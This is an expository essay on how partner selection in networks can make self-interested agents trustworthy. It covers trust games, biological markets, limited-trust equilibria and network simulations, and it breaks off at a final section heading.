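# Competing to be chosen: how partner selection in networks makes self-interested agents trustworthy

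## Why a self-interested agent might keep faith

Partner selection means choosing whom to deal with, such as which colleague to bring into a project, which supplier to buy from, or which animal to let live in the nest. Biologists, economists, psychologists and computer scientists all study it because it can change how agents behave as well as who ends up with whom. An agent is anything that chooses among possible actions, including people, animals, firms and computer programs. If agents can switch partners, one that cheats may run short of them. Honesty can then serve an agent's interests better than cheating, even if the agent doesn't care about anyone else's welfare.

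### One deal between strangers

In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) ran an experiment that economists now call the trust game. Two strangers start with $10 each. The first may send any part of their $10 to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever is sent. The second then decides how much to send back, if anything.

Suppose the first player sends all $10. The second now holds $40 and could return $15, which would leave them with $15 and $25, both better off than at the start. But a second player who cares only about money, and who will never meet the first again, does better by keeping all $40. A first player who expects this sends nothing, so both end with $10 and miss out on the extra $20 they could have shared.

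The prisoner's dilemma has the same trouble in a symmetrical form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. Here is a version with made-up numbers, A's payoff first:

| | B keeps faith | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps faith** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
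| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps faith, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by keeping faith. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by keeping faith. Cheating is therefore A's best response (the action that brings an agent the most, given what everyone else does) in both cases. The same holds for B, so both cheat and get 1 each. Their joint payoff, the sum of what both receive, is 2, but it would have been 6 if both had kept faith.

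That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its action alone. As the example shows, an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Agents can break promises without penalty and have no later chance to carry out threats, so neither helps.

Real people do not play quite like this. In the 1995 trust experiment, 30 of the 32 first players sent something, $5.16 on average, although the design ruled out reputation, contracts and punishment. But first players lost money on average, and *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf and colleagues, 2006) notes that many later experiments found the same. Anonymous strangers show some decency, then, but not enough to make trusting them profitable. If agents have no decency at all, something about the situation has to change before it makes sense to trust them.

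### Ways out

Altruism, in the everyday sense, could remove the dilemma by changing what the players want. If A and B each counted the other's payoff as heavily as their own, keeping faith with a faithful partner would be worth 6 to A and cheating only 5.

A self-interested agent might keep faith with a partner it could meet again. Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping can benefit the helper when the recipient can return the help later, which is called direct reciprocity. In the standard model, this works if the chance of another meeting exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit, so help with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 requires a chance greater than one in three. Under indirect reciprocity, a third party who sees or hears of the help then helps the helper, at a cost to itself.

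The remaining two ways concern what an agent can do about a partner who cheats. In partner control, the agent rewards or punishes a partner it cannot leave, to change how that partner behaves. In partner choice, the agent chooses, refuses or leaves partners according to how they behave.

Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022), in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, explain why agents should respond to cheating differently when they can change partners than when they can't. In the early models of reciprocity, an outside process paired the agents and kept them together. A strategy such as tit for tat, which cooperates with a partner who cooperates and withholds help from one who defects, does well there because an agent can influence its partner only by withholding help or otherwise punishing it. When other partners are easy to find, an agent that spends a round disciplining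 a cheat gives up the benefit it could have had from the best alternative. In the table above, two agents locked in mutual cheating earn 1 each per round while a faithful pair earns 3 each, so the cheated agent would do better to leave than to spend several rounds trying to reform its partner.

An agent can move to a better partner only if that partner accepts it. Good partners are in demand and can be choosy, so an agent that wants them must be worth choosing. This gives it a reason to treat its present partner well that has little to do with what that partner might do in return. Being inclined to punish may even make it less attractive as a partner. In an experiment by Arai and colleagues, with about 520 people in each of the United States and Japan, participants who thought others could easily find new partners reciprocated more and punished less.

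I would be wrong to treat the two as rivals, however.

Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, point out that leaving a partner affects that partner much as defecting would. They treat partner choice as an extension of partner control that adds outside options. Most real settings fall between forced pairing and a free market, with a few alternative partners and some difficulty in switching.

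### The market idea

Biologists took partner choice for granted in mating long before they studied it in cooperation. Hammerstein and Noë remark that nobody would lock one peacock and one peahen in a pen to find out why males have long trains. Yet until the early 1990s, most models of cooperation similarly included only two players, with no one else to choose.

*Biological markets* (Noë and Hammerstein, 1994), the founding paper of the alternative, makes its case with two imaginary animals. A snake, the "boa constructor", builds a nest in the desert and guards it against egg thieves. A "shadowbird" can lay its eggs there too, and its tail shades the nest. On average, two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. The bird could raise six young if growing a tail took no resources, but a short tail reduces that by the equivalent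 of one egg and a long tail by three. The bird must grow its tail before it seeks a nest to share.

When only one bird applies, the snake's preference for long tails makes no difference. The snake accepts a short-tailed bird because four eggs are better than two. The bird gets 5 with a short tail and 3 with a long one, so it grows a short tail.

Add a second bird. The snake has room for only one and takes the longer tail, or picks at random if the tails match. The birds' average payoffs are now these, with the first bird's given first:

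| | Second bird: short tail | Second bird: long tail |
|---|---|---|
| **First bird: short tail** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First bird: long tail** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, and both birds grow long tails. This time the dilemma is between the competitors, and the move that hurts a rival helps the snake. Selfish play ruined cooperation between the two strangers, but here it makes the competitors generous to whoever chooses between them.

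Competing to be chosen can make agents more generous without making the group richer. With two short-tailed birds, the three animals get 8 eggs in total (4 for the snake, 5 for the lodger and −1 for the bird turned away). With two long-tailed birds, they get 6, because competition moves benefits to the snake but wastes some of them.

Some evidence from real animals suggests that outside options matter in this way. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, and sometimes take a bite of healthy tissue. Hammerstein and Noë report that client fish able to travel between cleaning stations get better service than clients confined to one. They also describe an experiment with wild vervet monkeys in which a low-ranking female received a lot of grooming in return for food that only she could provide for her group. When the researchers enabled a second female to provide food, the first received significantly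 less grooming.

Noë and Hammerstein deliberately left cheating out of their 1994 model, which limits what it can tell us about trust. An animal that attracts a mate with its tail still has the tail after being chosen, but a business partner may be charming only until the contract is signed. To explain trustworthiness, we must also assume that past conduct helps predict future conduct and that choosers can learn about it without too much effort. Noë and Hammerstein show that effort matters even without cheating, because a market where offers are hard to compare can also settle into a state in which choosers aren't selective and suppliers offer little.

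Gilbert Roberts, in *Competitive altruism* (1998), brought the idea closer to reputation. He extended models of reciprocity to include differences in generosity and the freedom to choose partners. Individuals may then compete for the most generous partners, helpfulness can escalate, and the ungenerous may be left out. The reward for generosity need not be help in return; a generous animal might instead do better at finding a mate. *Why humans might help strangers* explains that the chooser need not sacrifice anything to reward the helper, because being picked for a venture that benefits both sides can be reward enough.

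### Which altruism the mechanism does without

It is doubtful that the "competitive altruism" of Roberts's title is altruism. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, in *The benefits of being seen to help others* (2021), prefer "competitive helping" for the escalation, because some biologists reserve "altruism" for acts that leave the helper worse off over its lifetime.

Part of the difficulty is that "altruism" has several meanings. Clavien and Chapuisat (2012) distinguish four in *Altruism across disciplines*, and three matter most here. In psychological altruism, the agent acts only from a wish to improve another's welfare. In behavioural altruism, the agent gives something up for another and has no foreseeable way of getting it back. In reproductive altruism, the act raises another organism's survival and reproduction and permanently lowers the actor's own, as when a worker honeybee spends its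 life rearing the queen's offspring. The fourth sense, preference altruism, is similar to psychological altruism but leaves open why the agent prefers to help.

Whether an act counts as altruistic depends on the period over which its effects are measured. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, insist on the whole lifetime. They class an act that brings a loss now but a larger gain later as mutually beneficial, and conclude that even Trivers's "reciprocal altruism" is misnamed.

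Partner selection requires none of the three. The agent does not have to care about its partner. It expects compensation in the form of later partnerships, so its behaviour is not behavioural altruism on the strict definition, and if the compensation arrives, it ends up ahead over its lifetime. It gives something up only within the single interaction, where it takes less than it could have. An agent may also care about its partners, since explaining why a habit benefits an agent leaves open what the agent feels.

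### When being chosen pays

A simple inequality, much cruder than the models in the literature, captures the core of the argument. Let an interaction be worth *v* to an agent that takes all it can get. Let trustworthiness cost it *c* per interaction. If it has *n*₀ interactions when selfish and *n*₁ when trustworthy, trustworthiness pays when

*n*₁(*v* − *c*) > *n*₀*v*.

If *v* = 3, *c* = 0.2, *n*₀ = 2 and *n*₁ = 3, the selfish agent earns 2 × 3 = 6 and the trustworthy one earns 3 × 2.8 = 8.4. The trustworthy agent earns less on each deal but more in total. It earns more in total whenever *c* is below *v*(1 − *n*₀/*n*₁), which is 1 here.

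Whether trustworthiness benefits the agent depends on the proportional gain in partnerships. If the agent already has 20 interactions and good conduct brings a twenty-first, it earns 21 × 2.8 = 58.8 by being trustworthy and 60 by being selfish. The same extra invitation no longer makes up for earning less on each deal. If nobody notices good conduct, or nobody is free to act on it, *n*₁ equals *n*₀, and being trustworthy leaves the agent worse off if it lowers earnings per deal at all.

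How many partnerships an agent can gain depends on who can reach it. In a network, some agents are linked to each other, and an agent's neighbours are those it has a direct link to. If only neighbours can deal with each other, an agent gains most from a good reputation when it has several neighbours who would otherwise have spread their invitations around. In an example from *Limited-Trust in Social Network Games* (Murray, Garg and Nagi, 2021), an agent with four selfish neighbours raises the invitations it receives from an average of 17/6 per round to 4 by becoming very slightly more trustworthy than they are.

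That calculation, like any best response, holds the neighbours' behaviour fixed. But the neighbours can make the same calculation and match the agent's conduct. The agent then loses its extra invitations but still has to make the sacrifices that good behaviour requires. It cannot safely go back to being selfish, because it would then be the one nobody invites.

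## How trustworthiness is priced and how invitations reward it

An agent has to give something up to get invitations, and how much it will give up usually depends on the size of the deal. A supplier might lose $50 to save a customer $500 but refuse to lose $5,000 to save the same customer $50,000. Murray, Garg and Nagi (2021), in *Limited-trust equilibria*, describe such agents with a single number, the trust level δ. It is the most an agent will give up in one interaction, compared with its selfish best choice, to raise the joint payoff.

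### A budget for generosity

Suppose an agent's partner has already moved, and the agent has two possible replies. The first gives the partner 4 and the agent 3, while the second gives the partner 2 and the agent 4. A selfish agent picks the second. The first has the higher joint payoff, 7 rather than 6, but gives the agent 1 less, so the agent picks it when δ is at least 1.

The same rule works for any number of replies. Write *a* for what a reply gives the partner, *b* for what it gives the agent, and *B* for the most the agent could get from any reply. The agent picks the reply that

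maximises *a* + *b*, subject to *B* − *b* ≤ δ.

If δ is zero, the agent is selfish, though it breaks ties in favour of the joint payoff. If δ is very large, the agent always picks the reply with the highest joint payoff, however low its own payoff.

In α-altruism, an older model of partial generosity, an agent maximizes its own payoff plus a fraction α of its partner's. If α is above one half, the agent will give up 1 so that its partner gains 2, and it will also give up 1,000 so that its partner gains 2,000, because only the ratio matters. Murray and colleagues think this is unrealistic. They also point out that small benefits to many people add up, so in a large group even a slightly altruistic agent may end up giving away all it can.

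A fixed limit avoids both problems, but it means that an agent with δ = 1 will give up 1 to bring its partner 1.01, yet won't give up 1.01 to bring its partner 1,000. That would be strange if the agent were acting out of kindness, but it is fairly normal for a budget, which is roughly what the three researchers have in mind. They describe δ as an investment, which the agent makes in the hope that others will return the favour and that its reputation will attract partners. The rule works the same way whatever the agent's motive.

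When two agents act at the same time, neither can respond to a move the other has already made. A limited-trust equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gives up more than its δ compared with its best response to the others, and no agent could raise the joint payoff further without exceeding that limit. Agents may randomise between moves.

Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both keep faith, 1 each if both cheat, 5 and 0 if only one cheats). Keeping faith costs A 2 if B keeps faith and 1 if B cheats. In both cases it raises the joint payoff (from 5 to 6, or from 2 to 5), so each agent keeps faith as often as its trust level allows. If B keeps faith with probability *q*, keeping faith costs A 1 + *q* on average. Two agents with the same δ, up to 2, therefore settle on the probability *p* that solves

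*p*(1 + *p*) = δ.

With δ = 0.75, each agent cooperates half the time and averages a payoff of 2.25, while two selfish agents would get 1 each. With δ = 2, both agents always cooperate and get 3 each.

Murray and colleagues prove that every finite game has at least one limited-trust equilibrium if all trust levels are above zero. Leon, Etesami and Nagi (2022) note in *Limited-Trust in Diffusion of Competing Alternatives over Social Networks* that finding one is PPAD-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for every game. They apply limited trust to rival products, such as two kinds of phone, that work best when friends own the same one. In their simulations, selfish buyers could settle on the less risky product even when the other was better for everyone. Buyers with some trust either reached the better product or drifted towards the worse one more slowly.

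Trust doesn't always raise the joint payoff. Two drivers who meet at a narrow junction may each wave the other through, then both set off and have to stop. Murray and colleagues construct a small game in which, for much the same reason, the only limited-trust equilibrium has a lower joint payoff than the selfish one. This was rare in the random games they generated. Two players with the same modest δ each gained about δ per game over selfish play when payoffs came from a geometric distribution, and about two-thirds of δ when payoffs came from a uniform one. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit of trust, because the researchers left out every game in which selfish play already produced the highest joint payoff and trust could not have raised it.

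### Moving first and moving second

On a network, one partner has to issue the invitation. The network model makes that partner the leader, which moves first, and makes the agent that accepts the follower, which sees the leader's move and replies. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The follower uses the rule above. The leader, if it knows the follower's trust level, can work out the reply to each of its own moves before choosing. Let *A* be the most the leader could get given those replies. If a move would bring the leader *a* and the follower *b*, the leader picks the move that

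maximises *a* + *b*, subject to *A* − *a* ≤ δ,

where δ is now the leader's own trust level.

A game from *Limited-trust equilibria* shows how the two trust levels interact. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower: left | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: up** | 6, 4 | 4, 5 |
| **Leader: down** | 5, 3 | 8, 1.5 |

If both are selfish, the follower would answer "up" with "right", leaving the leader with 4, and "down" with "left", leaving the leader with 5. The leader therefore goes down. Other trust levels lead elsewhere:

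| Leader's δ | Follower's δ | Payoffs | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5, 3 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 6, 4 | 10 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 8, 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6, 4 | 10 |

A follower with δ = 1 will give up 1 unit of payoff to answer "up" with "left". The leader knows this and can safely go up, so the follower ends with 4 rather than 3. The follower gains from its trustworthiness within a single game, even without a reputation.

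At δ = 1.5 the follower is too trusting. It would now also answer "down" with "right", which gives the leader 8, so a selfish leader plays "down" and the follower's payoff falls from 4 to 1.5. A trust level limits what an agent gives up after its partner has moved, but the partner may choose its move to exploit that generosity.

The leader can exploit the follower only if it knows the follower's trust level. Murray and colleagues also consider a cautious leader that assumes its follower is selfish. If both trust levels are 1.5, this leader goes up expecting to receive 4, but the follower's choice gives it 6. The joint payoff is 10, compared with 9.5 if the leader had known the follower's trust level. In a third version, which suits partners who already have a working relationship, the two coordinate, and each measures its sacrifice from what it would get if both were selfish. They can then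 reach (6, 4) even with trust levels of zero, since both prefer it to (5, 3). The network model uses the version in which the leader bases its choice on the follower's trust level, or on its best estimate of it.

In the last two rows of the outcome table, the leader's trust level rises from 0 to 2. The leader loses 2 and the follower gains 2.5, so the joint payoff rises. Murray and colleagues prove in the network paper that raising the leader's trust level always moves payoffs in these directions if it changes them. The follower's reply to each move depends only on the follower's own trust level, so the leader's possible outcomes stay the same. A higher δ just lets the leader consider outcomes it had ruled out because they lowered its own payoff too much. The leader switches to one of these only if it raises the joint payoff. Since the leader's own payoff falls, the follower must gain more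 than the leader loses. This is Lemma 1 of the paper, and its corollaries state that the leader's own payoff never rises with its trust level and the joint payoff never falls.

There is no corresponding theorem for the follower's trust level, although the invitation rule depends on one. A leader would usually prefer a more trustworthy follower, but it can earn less with one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a leader with δ = 1 can go up and get (5, 3) for certain. If it goes down, a selfish follower would choose (0, 6), while a follower with δ = 1 would choose (4.5, 5). With the selfish follower, the leader goes up and earns 5. With the trustworthy one, it goes down and earns 4.5, because it gives up only 0.5 of its own payoff to raise the joint payoff from 8 to 9.5.

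Murray and colleagues therefore assume that a leader choosing between two otherwise identical neighbours invites the one with the higher trust level. They justify this with the random games in their earlier paper. That evidence is less direct than they suggest, because the leader-follower trials reported there raise both partners' trust levels together and measure the joint payoff, not the leader's share. Still, the assumption seems reasonable. For an entirely selfish leader, it can be shown without simulation. The more trustworthy follower's reply to any given move leaves the leader at least as well off as the less trustworthy follower's reply would, so the leader's best option can't be worse. The leader can do worse with the more trustworthy partner only if it has some generosity of its own, and even then it ends up at most δ below the best it could have had with the less trustworthy one.

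### Who invites whom

Suppose that agents sit on a network and that their trust levels are fixed and known to everyone. In each round, an agent may invite up to *k* of its neighbours, each of them once, and it chooses those that offer it the highest expected payoff. It can accept any number of invitations, and it accepts every one from which it doesn't expect to lose. Only invitations are limited, which reflects ordinary life, where most people can support many projects but have time to lead only a few. If two neighbours invite each other in the same round, they play two separate games.

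Each invitation leads to a new game with new payoffs, drawn at random. An agent must therefore choose its partners before it knows which sacrifices the games will call for. Its total payoff for the round is

payoff from games it leads + payoff from games it joins.

If no game can bring a loss, nobody refuses an invitation, so an agent can lead its *k* games however selfish it is. By the corollary to Lemma 1, raising its trust level can then only reduce what it earns from those games. A more trustworthy agent also tends to earn less per game it joins, although the follower that went from 3 to 4 is an exception. If trustworthiness raises an agent's total earnings, it must therefore do so mainly by increasing the number of games the agent joins.

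That number changes in jumps, because an agent that overtakes a rival in some neighbour's ranking can gain a whole game at once. The expected payoff from a given partnership, by contrast, changes smoothly as δ rises, as Murray and colleagues prove for random games with continuous payoffs. A small rise in δ changes the agent's move in only a few individual games, and the effect of these switches is smooth when averaged over many games.

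While trust levels stay fixed, an agent's payoff depends only on agents within two links of it. The agent can invite only its neighbours, and they decide whether to invite it by comparing it with their other neighbours, who are its rivals. To predict their own payoff, a trader in a town of 50,000 people needs to know only about their customers and the other traders those customers use.

### One slightly better agent among seven

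The network paper illustrates this with seven agents, each of which may send two invitations per round. In every game, each partner has two possible moves, and each payoff comes from an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, so small payoffs are more common than large ones.

Two selfish agents playing a game each earn 3 on average. The follower chooses between two possible payoffs for itself and takes the larger. The smaller averages 1 and the larger exceeds it by 2 on average, so the follower averages 3. Because the follower ignores the leader's payoffs, each of the leader's two moves effectively gives the leader one random payoff. The leader takes the larger of these, so it also averages 3.

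Agent 7 is the agent with four neighbours whose invitations, as mentioned earlier, rise from 17/6 to 4. If everyone is selfish, all neighbours are equally attractive and each agent picks two of its own at random. Agents 1 and 3 have three neighbours each, so each of them invites agent 7 with probability 2/3. Agent 4 has four neighbours and invites agent 7 with probability 1/2. Agent 6 has only two neighbours and always invites both. In an average round, agent 7 therefore receives

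2/3 + 2/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 17/6

invitations. With the two games it leads, it plays 29/6 games worth 3 each, or 14.5 in total.

If agent 7 raises its trust level to 0.01 while the others stay selfish, all four neighbours prefer it to any rival, so it joins four games and leads two. Its payoff should rise to 6 × 3 = 18, minus a sacrifice of a few hundredths at most. In simulation, agent 7 earned 14.34 when everyone was selfish and 18.03 with the higher trust level. Cases like this underlie the claim by Murray and colleagues that a single slightly trustworthy agent can gain up to 25%.

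The same arithmetic gives the payoffs of the other six agents:

| Agent | Neighbours | Invitations received, all selfish | Invitations received, agent 7 at 0.01 | Payoff, all selfish | Payoff, agent 7 at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 7 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 2, 5, 7 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
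| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 4, 7 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

A tiny δ redistributes games among the agents but adds almost nothing to their total payoff. Agent 7's gain of 3.5 comes from agents 2, 5 and 6, which compete with it for invitations from agents 1, 3 and 4, although agents 2 and 5 aren't linked to agent 7. The seven agents still start 14 games, each worth 6 in total, so their average payoff stays at 12 (12.01 in simulation).

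The neighbours that prefer agent 7 also gain little from it. At δ = 0.01, the agent changes its reply only when its two payoffs are almost equal, which happens in about one case in 200. A selfish leader gains less than 0.01 per game by inviting agent 7 rather than an entirely selfish neighbour. Agent 7 thus earns 3.5 more per round for conduct that its partners would hardly notice. This result depends on neighbours knowing every trust level exactly and acting on any difference, however small. If they missed small differences, agent 7 would have to be noticeably more trustworthy than its rivals to win the same invitations.

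Going from 29/6 games to 6 leaves agent 7 ahead as long as it sacrifices less than 3 × (1 − 29/36), or about 0.58, per game on average. Once it is generous enough that its neighbours start to prefer it, further generosity gains it nothing, because every neighbour already invites it.

Trust creates value when enough agents show enough of it to change how the games are played. If all seven agents set δ = 2, they are equally attractive as partners, so invitations go out at random, as they did when everyone was selfish. But the games produce more value, and the average payoff rises by about 14.5%, from 12.01 to roughly 13.75.

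In their abstract, Murray and colleagues call the trust behind this gain "relatively minor". That understates a limit equal to two-thirds of what a selfish game is worth, although agents often sacrifice much less than the limit, and sometimes nothing. A trust level of 2 achieves about four-fifths of the largest possible gain. A formula in the earlier paper implies that if every game ended with the highest joint payoff available, partners would share about 7.09 per game on average instead of 6, an improvement of 18%.

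### When position matters more than trust

Agents in a real network would differ in trustworthiness. In another version of the example, trust levels rise in equal steps from 0 for agent 1 to 4 for agent 7. A further version reverses the order, so that agent 1 has the highest. These are the results over 1,000 simulated rounds:

| Agent | δ, rising order | Invited by | Payoff | δ, reversed order | Invited by | Payoff |
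|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | nobody | 7.75 | 4 | 2, 5, 7 | 15.56 |
| 2 | 0.67 | nobody | 7.36 | 3.33 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 20.45 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 5 | 11.04 | 2.67 | 2, 7 | 12.86 |
| 4 | 2 | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 21.06 | 2 | 6 | 9.96 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 1, 2, 3 | 15.19 | 1.33 | 1, 3, 4 | 18.06 |
| 6 | 3.33 | 4, 7 | 13.75 | 0.67 | nobody | 6.61 |
| 7 | 4 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 18.93 | 0 | 6 | 11.24 |

In the rising order, agent 7 is the most trustworthy and earns 18.93 per round. Agent 4 has half of agent 7's trust level and earns 21.06. Both receive invitations from all four of their neighbours, so both play six games. Agent 4 is less trustworthy than agents 5, 6 and 7, but it still gets all four invitations because it seldom competes with more than one of them at a time. Agent 2, for example, has no link to agents 6 or 7, so agent 4 is its second-best option after agent 5. Agent 6 has only two neighbours and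 invites both.

Agent 4's partners also have higher trust levels, averaging 3 over its six games, while agent 7's partners average 2, partly because the entirely selfish agent 1 invites agent 7 but has no link to agent 4. So agent 4 plays as many games as agent 7, with more generous partners, and has to give up less itself.

Reversing the order leaves agent 4's trust level at 2 and its links unchanged, but its payoff falls from 21.06 to 9.96. Agents 2, 5 and 7 now each have at least two other neighbours that are more trustworthy than agent 4, so only agent 6 still invites it. An agent's payoff can therefore differ greatly between neighbourhoods even when its own conduct stays the same.

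Agent 7 does better than agent 4 in the reversed order, with 11.24, despite being completely selfish. Agent 6 invites it anyway because it has no other partner available for its second game. Murray's (2021) dissertation, *Modeling trustworthy behavior and limiting the impact of selfishness*, describes "diva" behaviour, in which talented or well-connected agents find partners easily while acting mostly or entirely selfishly. Talent works differently from position, since a talented partner brings in more per game and can keep a larger share of it. But in both cases, the agent has something that its neighbours want and can't easily get elsewhere, so it needs less trustworthiness to win their invitations.

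The network's average earnings barely depend on which agents have which trust level. They are 13.59 in the rising order and 13.56 in the reversed one, about 13% above the selfish average. Both are slightly below the roughly 13.75 that agents earn when they all set δ = 2, although the average trust level is 2 in all three cases. Spreading trust evenly probably does a little better because the first units of δ help most. The smallest sacrifices come first, and an agent with δ = 4 can rarely use the last unit or two.

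### A separate trust level for each neighbour

An agent with one trust level for everybody has to be as generous to its least demanding neighbour as to its most demanding one. Murray and colleagues also let an agent set a different level for each neighbour, as people do when they treat a valued client better than a casual acquaintance.

In the rising order, agent 7 offers everyone a trust level of 4, which is more than it needs if the other agents' levels stay fixed. Agents 1 and 3 each choose two partners from agents 2, 5 and 7, so agent 7 only has to beat agent 2, which takes a level above 0.67. Agent 4 has agents 2, 5 and 6 as alternatives, so agent 7 has to beat agent 5, which takes a level above 2.67. Agent 6 will invite agent 7 at any level. Agent 7 could therefore keep all four invitations by offering just over 0.67 to agents 1 and 3, just over 2.67 to agent 4, and 0 to agent 6.

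The agent must still decide whether agent 4's invitation is worth 2.67. For each neighbour, it compares its payoffs at different trust levels, counting the payoff as zero if the neighbour wouldn't invite it or the game wouldn't be worth joining. The best level is often the lowest one that wins the invitation. If even that level means giving up more than the invitation is worth, the agent can be selfish towards that neighbour and go without the invitation.

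The calculation changes if the agent also wants to lead a game with the same neighbour. Its trust level then reduces its payoff in both games, so the best level may be lower. It may instead be higher if the neighbour would otherwise expect to lose from the game and refuse to play. For every neighbour, the agent works out the best level with and without an invitation. It has only *k* invitations, so it sends them to the neighbours for which leading a game adds the most.

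Choosing a separate trust level for each neighbour is in a sense easier than choosing one level for all of them. With a single level, a concession that wins over one neighbour also reduces what the agent earns with all the others, so it has to consider everyone together. Separate levels let it negotiate with each neighbour independently until it decides where to send its own invitations. This benefits the neighbours with good alternatives. Agent 6, which invites agent 7 every round, gets the worst treatment of the four neighbours.

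## What happens when every agent competes

Agent 7 did well in the seven-agent network because its rivals never reacted. Murray and colleagues also let every agent react. In each round, every agent looks at the trust levels the others had in the previous round, picks the level that would earn it the most if the others kept theirs, and plays at that level. Choosing a trust level is now itself a game, the trust-setting game. The researchers call it a "metagame" because its moves decide who plays the ordinary games with whom, and how.

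These agents are short-sighted, since each assumes that the others will keep their current trust levels, even though they are all making the same calculation. They also can't deceive anyone. Everyone sees a new trust level immediately, and the agent acts on it until the next round, so it can't announce a level of 10 and then act selfishly.

### Why agents outbid each other

When one agent raises its trust level and the others keep theirs fixed, it usually earns slightly less until it overtakes a rival for an invitation and gains another game. In Murray and colleagues' plot for an agent with 16 neighbours, earnings stay flat or fall gently except at a handful of points, where an extra game raises them sharply.

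Since the payoff decreases between jumps, an agent does best either at zero or just above some rival's level. The rival's best reply is often to go slightly higher.

Bidders at an auction can end up in the same race. *On Nash Dynamics of Matching Market Equilibria* (2011) gives an example in which two buyers who value an item equally both start by bidding zero. They outbid each other in tiny steps until the price reaches the item's full value, which leaves the winner no better off than the loser.

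Bidding a high level of trust takes less sacrifice than it seems, because an agent gives up payoff only in games that require it, and large sacrifices are rarely required. In the simulations described below, payoffs come from an exponential distribution with a mean of 4. Two such payoffs differ by more than 4 about 37% of the time, by more than 12 about 5% of the time, and by more than 30 about once in 1,800 cases. Raising trust from 0 to 4 therefore changes many of an agent's choices, while raising it from 12 to 30 changes very few. The expected sacrifice levels off as trust rises, so the bidding may never reach a point where winning stops being worthwhile.

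Competition among agents is also less wasteful than the shadowbirds' competition over tails, because an agent makes a sacrifice only if its partner gains more than the agent gives up. Competition can therefore push trust far beyond what anyone needs without doing much harm.

### Does the race have a resting point?

An equilibrium of the trust-setting game is a set of trust levels at which no agent would gain by changing only its own. The standard existence theorems don't apply because they require payoffs to vary continuously with each agent's choice, and in this game a small change in a trust level can make payoffs jump.

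Murray and colleagues get around this in Theorem 2. They assume that all games draw their payoffs from the same distribution, that no payoff is negative, and that a leader never expects to earn less with a more trustworthy follower. If agents choose trust levels from a closed interval, such as 0 to 30, then by the theorem the trust-setting game has at least one mixed Nash equilibrium, in which agents may choose their trust levels at random.

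The proof relies on a 1986 theorem by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin for games with discontinuous payoffs. Price wars are the classic example, since a seller that undercuts its rival by a cent can take the whole market. *Pass-through with Price Dispersion* (Albrecht and Whitmeyer, 2026) uses the same theorem for firms whose customers each compare only some of the available prices. Its argument is nearly the same as the one for trust, except that firms undercut each other instead of outbidding each other.

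The theorem allows an agent's payoff to jump, provided the payoff is bounded and jumps only at identifiable points. In the trust-setting game, it jumps only where the agent's trust level equals a rival's, because that is where a neighbour changes whom it invites.

The agents' total payoff must not suddenly drop at those points. This condition holds because two tied rivals have the same trust level and would earn the same from the invitation. When the invitation passes from one to the other, one gains exactly what the other loses, and the neighbour who sends it earns the same either way.

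Finally, a tied agent must be able to do at least as well by moving a tiny distance in a suitable direction. A tied firm can lower its price slightly, and a tied agent in the network can raise its trust level slightly. Either then gets all of the business instead of a share of it, while giving up almost nothing.

This last step has a problem at the top of the interval, which the proof doesn't discuss. An agent tied at 30 can't go higher, and if it goes lower it loses its share of the invitation. Albrecht and Whitmeyer check the corresponding point in their model, a margin of zero, where a firm can't undercut any further. Their condition holds there because customers who bring no profit aren't worth winning. That reasoning doesn't apply here because a tie at the maximum trust level is worth something. The conclusion very likely still holds. Later existence theorems require only that agents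 can protect their payoffs against small moves by others, and an agent at the maximum can do this because its rivals can only move down.

Even with that repaired, Theorem 2 guarantees very little. The equilibrium need not be trustworthy, since the theorem covers a network of two agents, who have no rivals and both choose zero. There may be several equilibria with quite different amounts of trust. The theorem doesn't cover networks in which some agents offer better opportunities than others, which is where Murray's "divas" appear.

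It also does not show that agents who keep responding to each other will reach an equilibrium. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study two players who take turns to give their best response in a game with random payoffs. Play always ends up repeating a loop of moves, and an equilibrium without randomising is the shortest possible loop. If the two players' payoffs are unrelated, a game has one such equilibrium on average, however many moves are available, but the expected number of loops grows with the number of moves. If the players have identical interests, every loop is an equilibrium and they always settle, but two agents competing for the same invitation do not have identical interests.

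*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that for some games, any continuous or step-by-step process of adjustment must sometimes end up somewhere other than a Nash equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) points out that this proof uses the most restrictive definition of convergence and a particular game with three moves per player, so the result may not carry over to typical games. Still, a proof that an equilibrium exists is not by itself a reason to expect competing agents to settle down, so someone has to run the process to find out what they do.

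### Most agents go as high as they can

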